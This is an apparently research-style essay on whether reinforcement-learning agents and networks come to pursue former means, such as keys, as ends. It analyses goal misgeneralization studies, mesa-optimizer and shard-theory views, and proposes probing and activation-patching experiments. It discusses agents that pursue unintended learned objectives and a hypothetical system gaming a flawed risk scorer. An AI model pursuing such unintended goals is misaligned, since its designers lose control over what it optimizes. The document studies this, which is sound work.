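An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), showed how precisely a goal can sometimes be located inside a network. It examined a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

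Mini and colleagues found 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations that roughly mapped the maze. Eleven of the channels tracked the cheese. The researchers could often make the network go to a part of the maze by setting one matching activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner.

They also replaced the activations in all eleven channels with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure is a control for the disruption caused by the replacement itself.

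Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing the channels, so the network must have encoded the cheese elsewhere too. Likewise, if experimenters erase "key" from one part of a worker and see no change, they may have missed another copy.

Some of these edits may also have changed the network's perception rather than its goal. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese, then subtracted it while the network ran. This made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. An edit that turns the worker back from the corridor might make it behave as if there were no key there. To check, experimenters could make the same edit during a genuine "key" errand and see whether the worker searches for the key elsewhere or stops looking for it.

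### Switching the goal at step 5

For a worker with memory, experimenters could combine probes and interventions in a single test. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted from the agent's memory which squares it would later step onto, and from which direction. To check that the probes weren't just computing this from the board, they trained others on the board alone, which did much worse.

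Bush and colleagues then added the probes' weights to the agent's memory to make it plan a different route. In 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes, the agent normally took the short one. When they changed the last of its three memory layers, it solved the level by the long path in 98.8% of cases, compared with an average of 27.8% when they added random weights of similar size. The results with random weights varied widely, so one random control would not have been enough. These edits changed the agent's route without changing its goal, since it was still solving the puzzle.

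In the key example, the worker starts four steps before the junction, with the door open and the order "key". When it reaches the junction, just before its fifth step, the manager changes the order to "exit". In a comparison run, the order is "exit" from the start. The first four steps are the same for both orders, so at the junction the two workers have seen the same things and made the same moves. Any difference between their memories comes from the old order.

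The experimenters train one probe to read the current order from the worker's memory and another to read the previous one. The training errands need to include several orders, such as "window", and changes in both directions. If every change went from "key" to "exit", the second probe could predict the previous order from the current one, even if the memory held no trace of the previous order.

The comparison run already separates memory from weights. At the junction, both workers have the same input, view and weights. If the switched worker goes east and the comparison worker leaves, the difference must come from something carried over from earlier steps. So if the switched worker's whole memory were replaced with the comparison worker's, it would have to leave too. If it didn't, the experimenters would have missed some other place where the agent stores the past, such as the sum of recent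 goals in FeUdal Networks.

It is more informative to replace only the part of the memory that encodes the old goal:

m′ = m + (u · d − u · m) u

Here m is the switched worker's memory, d is the comparison worker's memory, and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, along which the probe distinguishes an old "key" order from an old "exit" order. Everything else in the memory stays the same.

| Switched worker | Worker with "exit" from the start | Old goal after the switch | Switched worker after the partial replacement | Best-supported explanation |
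|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Leaves | Fades | Leaves | The worker follows its input |
| Leaves | Leaves | Still readable | Leaves | The memory has a trace of the old goal that doesn't control this choice |
| Goes east | Leaves | Still readable | Leaves | The stored old goal drives the trip |
| Goes east | Leaves | Readable or not | Goes east | Something else in memory drives the trip, or the probe missed part of the old goal |
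| Goes east | Goes east | Readable or not | Goes east | The weights send the worker east, or it can't carry out "exit" |

Real results will often fall between these cases. Suppose the switched worker steps through the door 20% of the time, the comparison worker does so 95% of the time, and the partial replacement raises the switched worker's figure to 80%. The replacement has then restored

(80 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 0.8

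or 80% of the difference. The rest may come from traces of "key" that the probe did not find.

The experimenters also need controls. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited the memory of a network that predicts how two colliding objects move. A single edit had to make the network predict the intended future and keep predicting it for 12 steps. They compared this edit with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. Edits to an object's speed passed, but edits to its position failed the tests for specificity. Their network only makes predictions, but the same controls would suit experiments on a worker.

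Replacing the trace of "key" with a trace of "window" would be an especially useful test. If the worker then went to the window despite the order "exit", the memory would be supplying a particular goal, not just slowing its response to new orders. The experimenters should also watch the worker for several steps after each edit. If it starts towards the door and then turns back, another part of the network may have restored the old goal.

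The test is harder to run once the worker is in the corridor, because the comparison worker is outside by then. The experimenters could override the comparison worker's moves and walk it down the corridor, keeping its order as "exit". Its memory would include the corridor but never the order "key". If it also continues to the key once they release it, the sight of the corridor or the walk down it may be enough to keep a worker going.

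Even the clearest result, in which the stored old goal causes the worker to go to the key, has two possible explanations. The worker may be treating "key" as its current order and still trying to obey it. Or it may have registered the order "exit" and be going to the key anyway. The experimenters could distinguish these by training the worker in advance to light a lamp that matches its current order. A worker that lights the "key" lamp has probably mistaken the old order for the current one.

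Suppose instead that the worker lights the "exit" lamp, finds the side passage when the corridor is closed, and keeps seeking the key until the experimenters remove the stored "key". It would then have registered the new order while a separate goal guided its choice of means, which is close to valuing in the functional sense. But a simple link from the input might light the lamp without affecting how the worker chooses its route. The experimenters would therefore need to confirm that "exit" can control its route in other situations, such as a room without a key.

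### What a critic can add

Many agents learn with a critic, a network or part of one that estimates how much reward will follow. After the switch, experimenters can run the worker's critic on each move under both goals. At the junction, an accurate critic would give the Q-values from the original example: 0.6 for stepping east and 0.4 for the door under "key", and 0.3 and 0.5 under "exit".

The best value is higher under "key" than under "exit" because the key is one step closer, so the difference doesn't mean that the worker prefers the key. The useful comparison is between the two moves under the same goal.

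If the critic correctly rates the door higher under "exit" and the worker still goes east, the worker's policy has not yet learned what its critic has, and more practice should help. If the critic rates going east higher even under "exit", it has learned something false about that order. For instance, it may have trained mostly with a locked door, where the worker had to fetch the key to get out.

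The critic's values along the route can help show whether it treats the key as a means or an end. With the order "exit" and a locked door, the value at the junction is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, because fetching the key and then leaving takes 13 steps. The value rises to 0.1 when the worker picks up the key and keeps rising on the way back, to 0.9 one step from the exit. With the order "key", the value rises from 0.6 at the junction to 0.9 one step from the key, then drops to 0 because the errand is over. A critic that showed the second pattern under the order "exit" would be treating the key as the end of the errand.

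However, the critic may have no influence on the worker after training. But the agent in Bastankhah and colleagues' study uses its critic directly when it has a fixed set of moves. It gives each move a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where τ controls how random its choices are. If the worker did this with τ = 0.1 and chose only between these two moves, then when ordered to "exit" it would choose the door e² times as often as the corridor, or about 88% of the time. Changing the critic's values would then immediately change the worker's behaviour.

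For continuous movements, Bastankhah and colleagues train a separate policy to favour actions to which the critic assigns high values. After training, designers can delete the critic and the agent will move as before. If the critic still assigns a high value to the key, that may therefore show what the policy learned from, but it can't be causing the current trip. Experimenters can check by changing only the critic's output while the worker walks. If the worker's path stays the same, the critic isn't guiding it.

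## Whether manager–worker agents are a fair model of single networks

The worry that means will turn into ends mostly concerns single networks, which have no built-in manager. Feudal agents could still be a useful model of them, because a single network may also compute that something is useful and later act on that result without using the reason behind it.

Suppose a single network trains on the task reward in a building where the door is always locked. It learns that stepping east at the junction, towards the key, is worth 8.7, and that trying the door first is worth 8.6 because it wastes a step. After training, someone unlocks the door. Leaving through it is now worth 9.5, but the network's stored estimates still favour the key by 0.1, so it walks east. In the feudal agent, the manager estimates that the key is useful and gives the worker a reward of 1 for reaching it. The worker pursues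 that reward but has no information about why the key is useful. Both agents take the same four steps, although the door no longer needs a key.

This network has an outdated estimate of a means' value, but the means has not yet become an end. That would happen if the network went on to treat the stored value as worth having in itself, an error that Marklund and colleagues showed can be disastrous in some environments. A feudal worker is already in a similar position, and experimenters can study it with a known goal and a record of every order. Four differences limit what they can learn from it about single networks.

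### The goal input

Most of the tests in the key example depend on experimenters being able to write "exit" into a worker's goal input and see whether it follows the instruction. A single network may have no such input, so it may never have been told to stop pursuing the key, and it may be unclear whether it is following an old instruction or acting from habit.

The best reply is that some single networks have something close to a goal input. A language model receives its task in a prompt, which a user can change. Kobayashi and colleagues also found subgoals inside networks that had never been given any, and could switch between them by changing the activations at one layer. If a single network contains a goal that experimenters can find and replace, the comparison with a worker is reasonable. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks generally contain such goals.

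### An end from the first day

The key was never a means for the worker, so watching the worker can't show how a means becomes an end.

A defender can reply that the worker models the result of terminalization rather than the process. Researchers can study how an established end responds to a new order, a blocked corridor or a loss of value without knowing how it became established. This is a good reply, but it gives up the half of the original question about how ends become established. It also means that researchers can't use the frequency of stale goals in feudal agents to estimate how often single networks acquire new ends.

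Designers could try to reproduce the process by training a worker first on the task reward and later on the goal reward. They would then know when the key started to earn reward for its own sake. But they would have made that change themselves. In the case that worries people, the network changes while the task reward stays the same.

### What training wears away

When a single network fetches a useless key during training, the trip reduces its task reward, so training can correct the mistake, but a fully blind worker gets no such correction.

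We can estimate how fast the correction would be. Let p be the probability that the network fetches the key when the door is open, and let θ be a number in its weights that controls this choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the door is open on a share f of errands, a standard policy-gradient method changes θ on an average errand by

η × f × p(1 − p) × (8.7 − 9.5)

where η is the learning rate. The last bracket is negative, so training makes the useless trip less likely. For a blind worker with the order "key", the bracket becomes 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, so training makes the trip more likely.

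The factor p(1 − p) is small when the network almost always fetches the key, because it then rarely tries the door and rarely finds out that leaving is better. With η = 0.1, this is roughly how many errands it takes before the network fetches the key only half the time:

| Initial chance of fetching the key | Door open on every errand | Door open on 5% of errands |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 170 | 3,300 |
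| 99% | 1,350 | 27,000 |
| 99.9% | 12,700 | 253,000 |

If the door is never open during training, the trip never becomes less likely. But real networks have many weights that affect the same choice, and they can learn about this door from other doors, so the figures are only a guide to what makes correction slow.

*What goals will AIs have?*, an essay about a hypothetical future AI system, considers the argument that training will remove any goal that reduces reward, leaving an agent that pursues reward itself. It replies that situations in which the goal reduces reward may be rare or absent in training, and that training has a finite number of steps. The first point corresponds to a small f, and the second to stopping before the correction is complete.

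There is some evidence that a few corrective examples can have a large effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when they later put it elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behavior. But those agents saw the randomly placed coins throughout training, so the result shows that training can prevent a mistaken goal from forming, which may be easier than removing an established one.

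Another of their experiments was less encouraging. They trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region around a maze's top-right corner. Unless the region was quite large, the agents still used location as a guide, even though this sometimes led them to the wrong square.

The best reply to this difference is that training usually ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a trained network's actions no longer depend directly on the objective its designers used to train it. If someone unlocks the door after the weights are frozen, the task reward can correct neither a single network nor a reward-blind worker.

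Even when both are frozen, a single network and a reward-blind worker have different training histories. The single network's subgoals went through training on the task reward, so the ones that remain were probably useful, reduced the reward very little, or were rarely tested. In a feudal agent, only the manager is trained on the task reward, so the worker's goals don't get this correction. The frozen worker is therefore a better model of a single network whose surroundings change after training than of one that kept a useless subgoal during training.

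### Nothing to weigh the key against

A fully reward-blind worker has no reason to go to the exit unless the manager sends it there. A single network that had come to value the key would probably value the exit too, and would have to weigh the two against each other.

Suppose such a network values picking up the key at k, on top of the task reward. With the door open, fetching the key and then leaving is worth 8.7 + k, and leaving at once is worth 9.5, so the network fetches the key only if k is above 0.8. If the key is n steps from the junction, the round trip reduces the reward by 0.2n. Experimenters could therefore estimate k by moving the key further away until the network stopped fetching it. They could also make the door shut permanently once the network took the key, in which case the network would give up the exit only if k were above 9.9.

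A blind worker with the order "key" gives up the exit even if the task reward for leaving is 1,000. This choice doesn't show how strongly it values the key, because it wasn't trained to want anything it gives up.

The natural reply is to use a partly blind worker, such as the one in FeUdal Networks. Designers can vary the weight on the goal reward and see when the worker starts to prefer the key. This makes the worker more like a single network with two ends, but the designers still choose how much weight each end gets, which would be one of the main things to find out in a single network.

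### Keys and chests

Experiments on single networks can show whether anything like terminalization happens without a manager. For each experiment, we can ask whether a means became an end, whether an earlier end persisted, or whether a cue attracted the agent.

In the best-known example, now several years old, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward for that chest and did not increase its total reward.

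Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a means becoming an end. The designers never rewarded the agent for collecting keys, which were only a means to reward, but it pursued them even when they were no longer useful. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn because keys give more frequent feedback than chests.

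But the experiment does not show that the agent first pursued keys for the sake of chests and then for their own sake. It may have learned to approach keys directly from the beginning, because doing so usually led to reward. To show such a change, experimenters would need to test copies of the network saved at different points in training and find that an earlier copy left surplus keys alone while a later one collected them.

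The agent also sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. That looks like attraction to a cue, although an agent that valued keys could also mistake a picture for a real key. Blocking the usual route to a key, as in the corridor test, would help distinguish these two explanations.

A further experiment complicates the idea that a network stores the value of a means and then acts on it. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated the value of its situation, and an actor, which chose its moves. The critic gave the highest values to places beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimates fell. The actor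 had learned something like "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall". Such a network may therefore retain a tendency to act rather than a judgement about what is valuable.

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they had tested on altered mazes, a maze where it needed a key to get through a door. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs.

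Of its moves, 97.2% were on a shortest route to the goal. Of the rest, 75% went towards the key, but these were only about 2% of all its moves, and some would have gone that way by chance.

In another maze, the model could choose between two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it had no preference between the paths, it would have done so about half the time, though it might have favoured that path for reasons unrelated to the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in a matching maze without a key.

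Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully suppress the association. If so, the key attracted the model as a cue. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, so the model may sometimes have collected the key as a precaution, which would still be treating it as a means. The experiment does not show that keys were once a means for this model and later became an end.

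Their probes suggest that errors about where things are may also explain many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal. In ordinary mazes without keys, a small neural network trained on the model's activations identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of the squares, while a linear probe identified about 39%. The model therefore represented the maze, but imprecisely. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze that the probe decoded.

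These results also bear on the missing goal input. The probe could read the goal's location from one layer, but replacing activations at a single layer with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal had moved did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations at every layer at once.

### Goals from an earlier stage of training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an old goal when training moves on to a new one. They trained each of 12 agents to navigate mazes to one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, producing 96 more. They tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

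Only the 96 agents trained in two stages could show whether an old goal persists, and on average it did. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Features that appeared only in the first goal attracted the two-stage agents much more than they attracted agents that had never trained on them.

In these experiments, the agents kept an earlier goal that they had valued as an end. Reaching the first object had earned reward directly, so it was never a means to the second. The second stage also did little to discourage this preference. In the runs without distracting objects, the only object in each maze was the new goal, so an agent that still liked blue diamonds never lost reward by going to one.

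Brown and Young's mathematical model shows how this works. It gives each object a value v, which determines how likely the agent is to go to it. Training on a new goal raises that goal's value to a fixed level, 1/τ, and changes the value of the old goal according to how similar the two are:

new v(old) = v(old) + (1/τ − v(new)) × sim(old, new) / sim(new, new)

The similarities come from fitting the model to the agents' behaviour, as does τ, which is 0.698. We can use their figures for an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on a blue diamond, then on a red cross. After the first stage, the diamond has a value of 1/0.698 = 1.43 and the cross has a value of −0.17. The similarity between the two is −1.04, and that of the cross with itself is 12.57. The second stage therefore changes the diamond's value by

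(1.43 + 0.17) × (−1.04 / 12.57) = −0.13

which leaves it at 1.30. In the model, an agent alone in a maze with a blue diamond would go to it 79% of the time, compared with 81% before the second stage. The old preference survives because learning about the cross hardly involves it.

The result would be different if the old goal were present as a distraction while the agent learned the new one, because the model would then include a term that lowers the old goal's value in proportion to how often the agent goes to it. The same condition applies in the key example, where training corrects the useless trip only if the door is sometimes open and the network sometimes leaves.

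Predictions that ignored the first stage had an average error of 0.204, clearly worse than the full model's 0.151. Predictions that included both goals but ignored their order were almost as good as the full model's, with an error of 0.153. Early goals do not seem to have had extra influence on these agents because they came first. They persisted mostly because later training added new preferences without removing the old ones. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so the size of the effect may differ in other runs or networks.

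### Whether a trained network has a separable goal

The feudal worker is a good model of a single network only if the network also has something that plays the role of the worker's goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way this could happen. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training might produce a network that is an optimizer, and its objective might differ from the one its designers used. In one example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, but all the doors in training are red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its designers would see the difference only when the doors were blue.

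On this view, an objective is part of how a network works internally, so behaviour alone doesn't establish that a network has one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A network that shows terminalization would therefore search for routes to keys, using a score for keys that no longer depends on what keys are for.

The feudal agent's manager keeps sending orders to the worker after training ends, while a training process stops acting on the network. The manager and worker are therefore an imperfect model of a training process and the network it trains. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that an optimizer in their sense is the whole network, not a smaller agent that has formed inside it.

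Others doubt that reward puts an objective into a network at all, and argue that it strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. If opening a chest always requires a key, training strengthens key-collecting along with chest-opening, and the network need not represent reward or what keys are for. *Shard Theory* calls the resulting computations "shards". A shard steers behaviour only in the situations that activate it. For example, a baby that has enjoyed red lollipops may reach for a red disc whenever one is in view. Similarly, a key shard could make a network approach visible keys without making it search for one behind a wall.

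Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI system has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. They think talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour, and that asking for the true goal behind those patterns can be a mistake. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots in the frog's surroundings are usually flies, and there may be no fact about whether the frog is after flies or small black dots. The same could be true of the agent that pursued both keys and pictures of keys.

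They also argue that a separate "goal slot" makes a network less efficient. A network that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal, and it can't take as many shortcuts. Designers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task than by joining separately trained parts.

This argument is strongest for networks that have only had one goal. Flexibility is useful to a feudal worker, despite its drawbacks, because the worker's orders change during training. It is similarly useful to a language model that follows many different instructions, but not to an agent trained only to open chests. Hubinger and colleagues' picture may therefore fit some single networks and the shard picture others, depending on how varied their training was.

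An explicit objective may not fully explain a system's behaviour, which also depends on which options the system considers and on flaws in how it scores them. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that the second network wrongly rates as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. Similarly, a network could score routes by whether they lead to a key and still never find the side passage, because it only considers the corridor. It would have a stored objective but lack the flexible pursuit that valuing requires on the functional account.

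Langosco and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by defining goals through behaviour. They ask which assumption better predicts an agent's path, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to its goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The measure separates competent pursuit of the wrong goal from failure, but it does not require the network to contain a search process or an explicit objective.

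### Managed and unmanaged goals

Another proposal replaces the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals with one between managed and unmanaged parts of a mind. A mind that wants caffeine might start a process for getting coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the mind decides on tea, it needs the coffee process to stop rather than keep pursuing a trip to the café. It can manage the process by limiting what it considers, checking on it or shutting it down. A process appears to have an instrumental goal if it is managed, and a terminal goal if nothing can overrule it. Many cases fall between these extremes.

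This proposal suits the feudal worker better than the older terms do. The key is an end for the worker, but the worker is also managed, because the manager can replace the order. Terminalization would then mean that the manager loses control, so the worker keeps going to the key after the manager sends "exit". That can happen even if the key was an end from the start, so the proposal partly answers the objection that nothing in the worker turns from a means into an end.

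However, a worker can be unmanaged without being attached to the key, either because its manager can't interrupt it or because it walks east from habit. Being unmanaged may be necessary for a part to have a terminal goal in this sense, but it isn't enough.

The proposal also assumes that a mind has parts. A feudal agent is built with them, but in a single network experimenters would first have to find one process that starts and stops another. If the network is instead a collection of shards, an old tendency could persist without any manager having lost control of it.

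The proposal's alternative to close management is trust, where one part relies on a second part because the second prefers to cooperate. A manager might be able to trust a worker in this way if the worker treats each order as a clue to what the manager wants.

### Workers that keep the task reward

Some designs lie between a blind worker and a single network. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each subtask the original task reward and add a bonus for where it ends. The worker maximises

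task reward along the way + estimated value of the place where it stops + bonus

They tested this in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the exit in the second room gave a reward of 1, and each step in an area on the direct path to the hallway gave a reward of −1. The subtask was to reach the hallway. The agent learned to walk around that area when the bonus weight was 1 and straight through it when the weight was 100. With a weight of 10, its behaviour was in between. The size of the bonus therefore determined how much task reward the agent would give up to reach its subgoal.

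The agent could also skip the subgoal. In the second room, close to the exit, an agent with a weight of 1 went directly to the exit instead of turning back for the hallway bonus. A worker rewarded only for reaching the hallway would have turned back.

In the key example, let b be the bonus for stopping with the key. When the door is open, fetching the key is worth 8.7 + b, which is −0.4 for the walk, plus 9.1 for being in the east room with the key, plus the bonus. Leaving at once is worth 9.5. A worker with a bonus of 2 therefore fetches the key, but one with a bonus of 0.5 leaves through the open door, even though its subtask is to fetch the key.

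The choice of bonus matters a great deal. Sutton and colleagues base it on one of the highest values a feature has had, so that the agent can prepare a skill for times when the feature is useful. If keys were valuable while the door was locked, a worker could still get a large bonus for fetching one after the door opens. The method deliberately preserves an old value, much like the leftover key bonus that made a manager order useless trips.

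In their system, though, the worker's skill is only an option for a planner. The planner predicts how much task reward each skill will bring and where it will end, then compares the skill with the alternatives. If its predictions and values are up to date, it will choose to leave through the open door instead of using the skill. Planning with the skill that avoided the penalized area was much faster than planning with single steps alone, while planning with a skill that took the shortest path was slower.

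Designers could use the bonus to compare workers with single networks more directly. They could train several workers, each with a different bonus, starting from 0, then open the door after training and record how far each would walk for a useless key. They could then run the same test on a single network trained only on the task reward. If it walked as far as a worker with a bonus of 2, that bonus would be a measure of its persistence, but designers would still need the tests for habit and memory to find out why it kept going.
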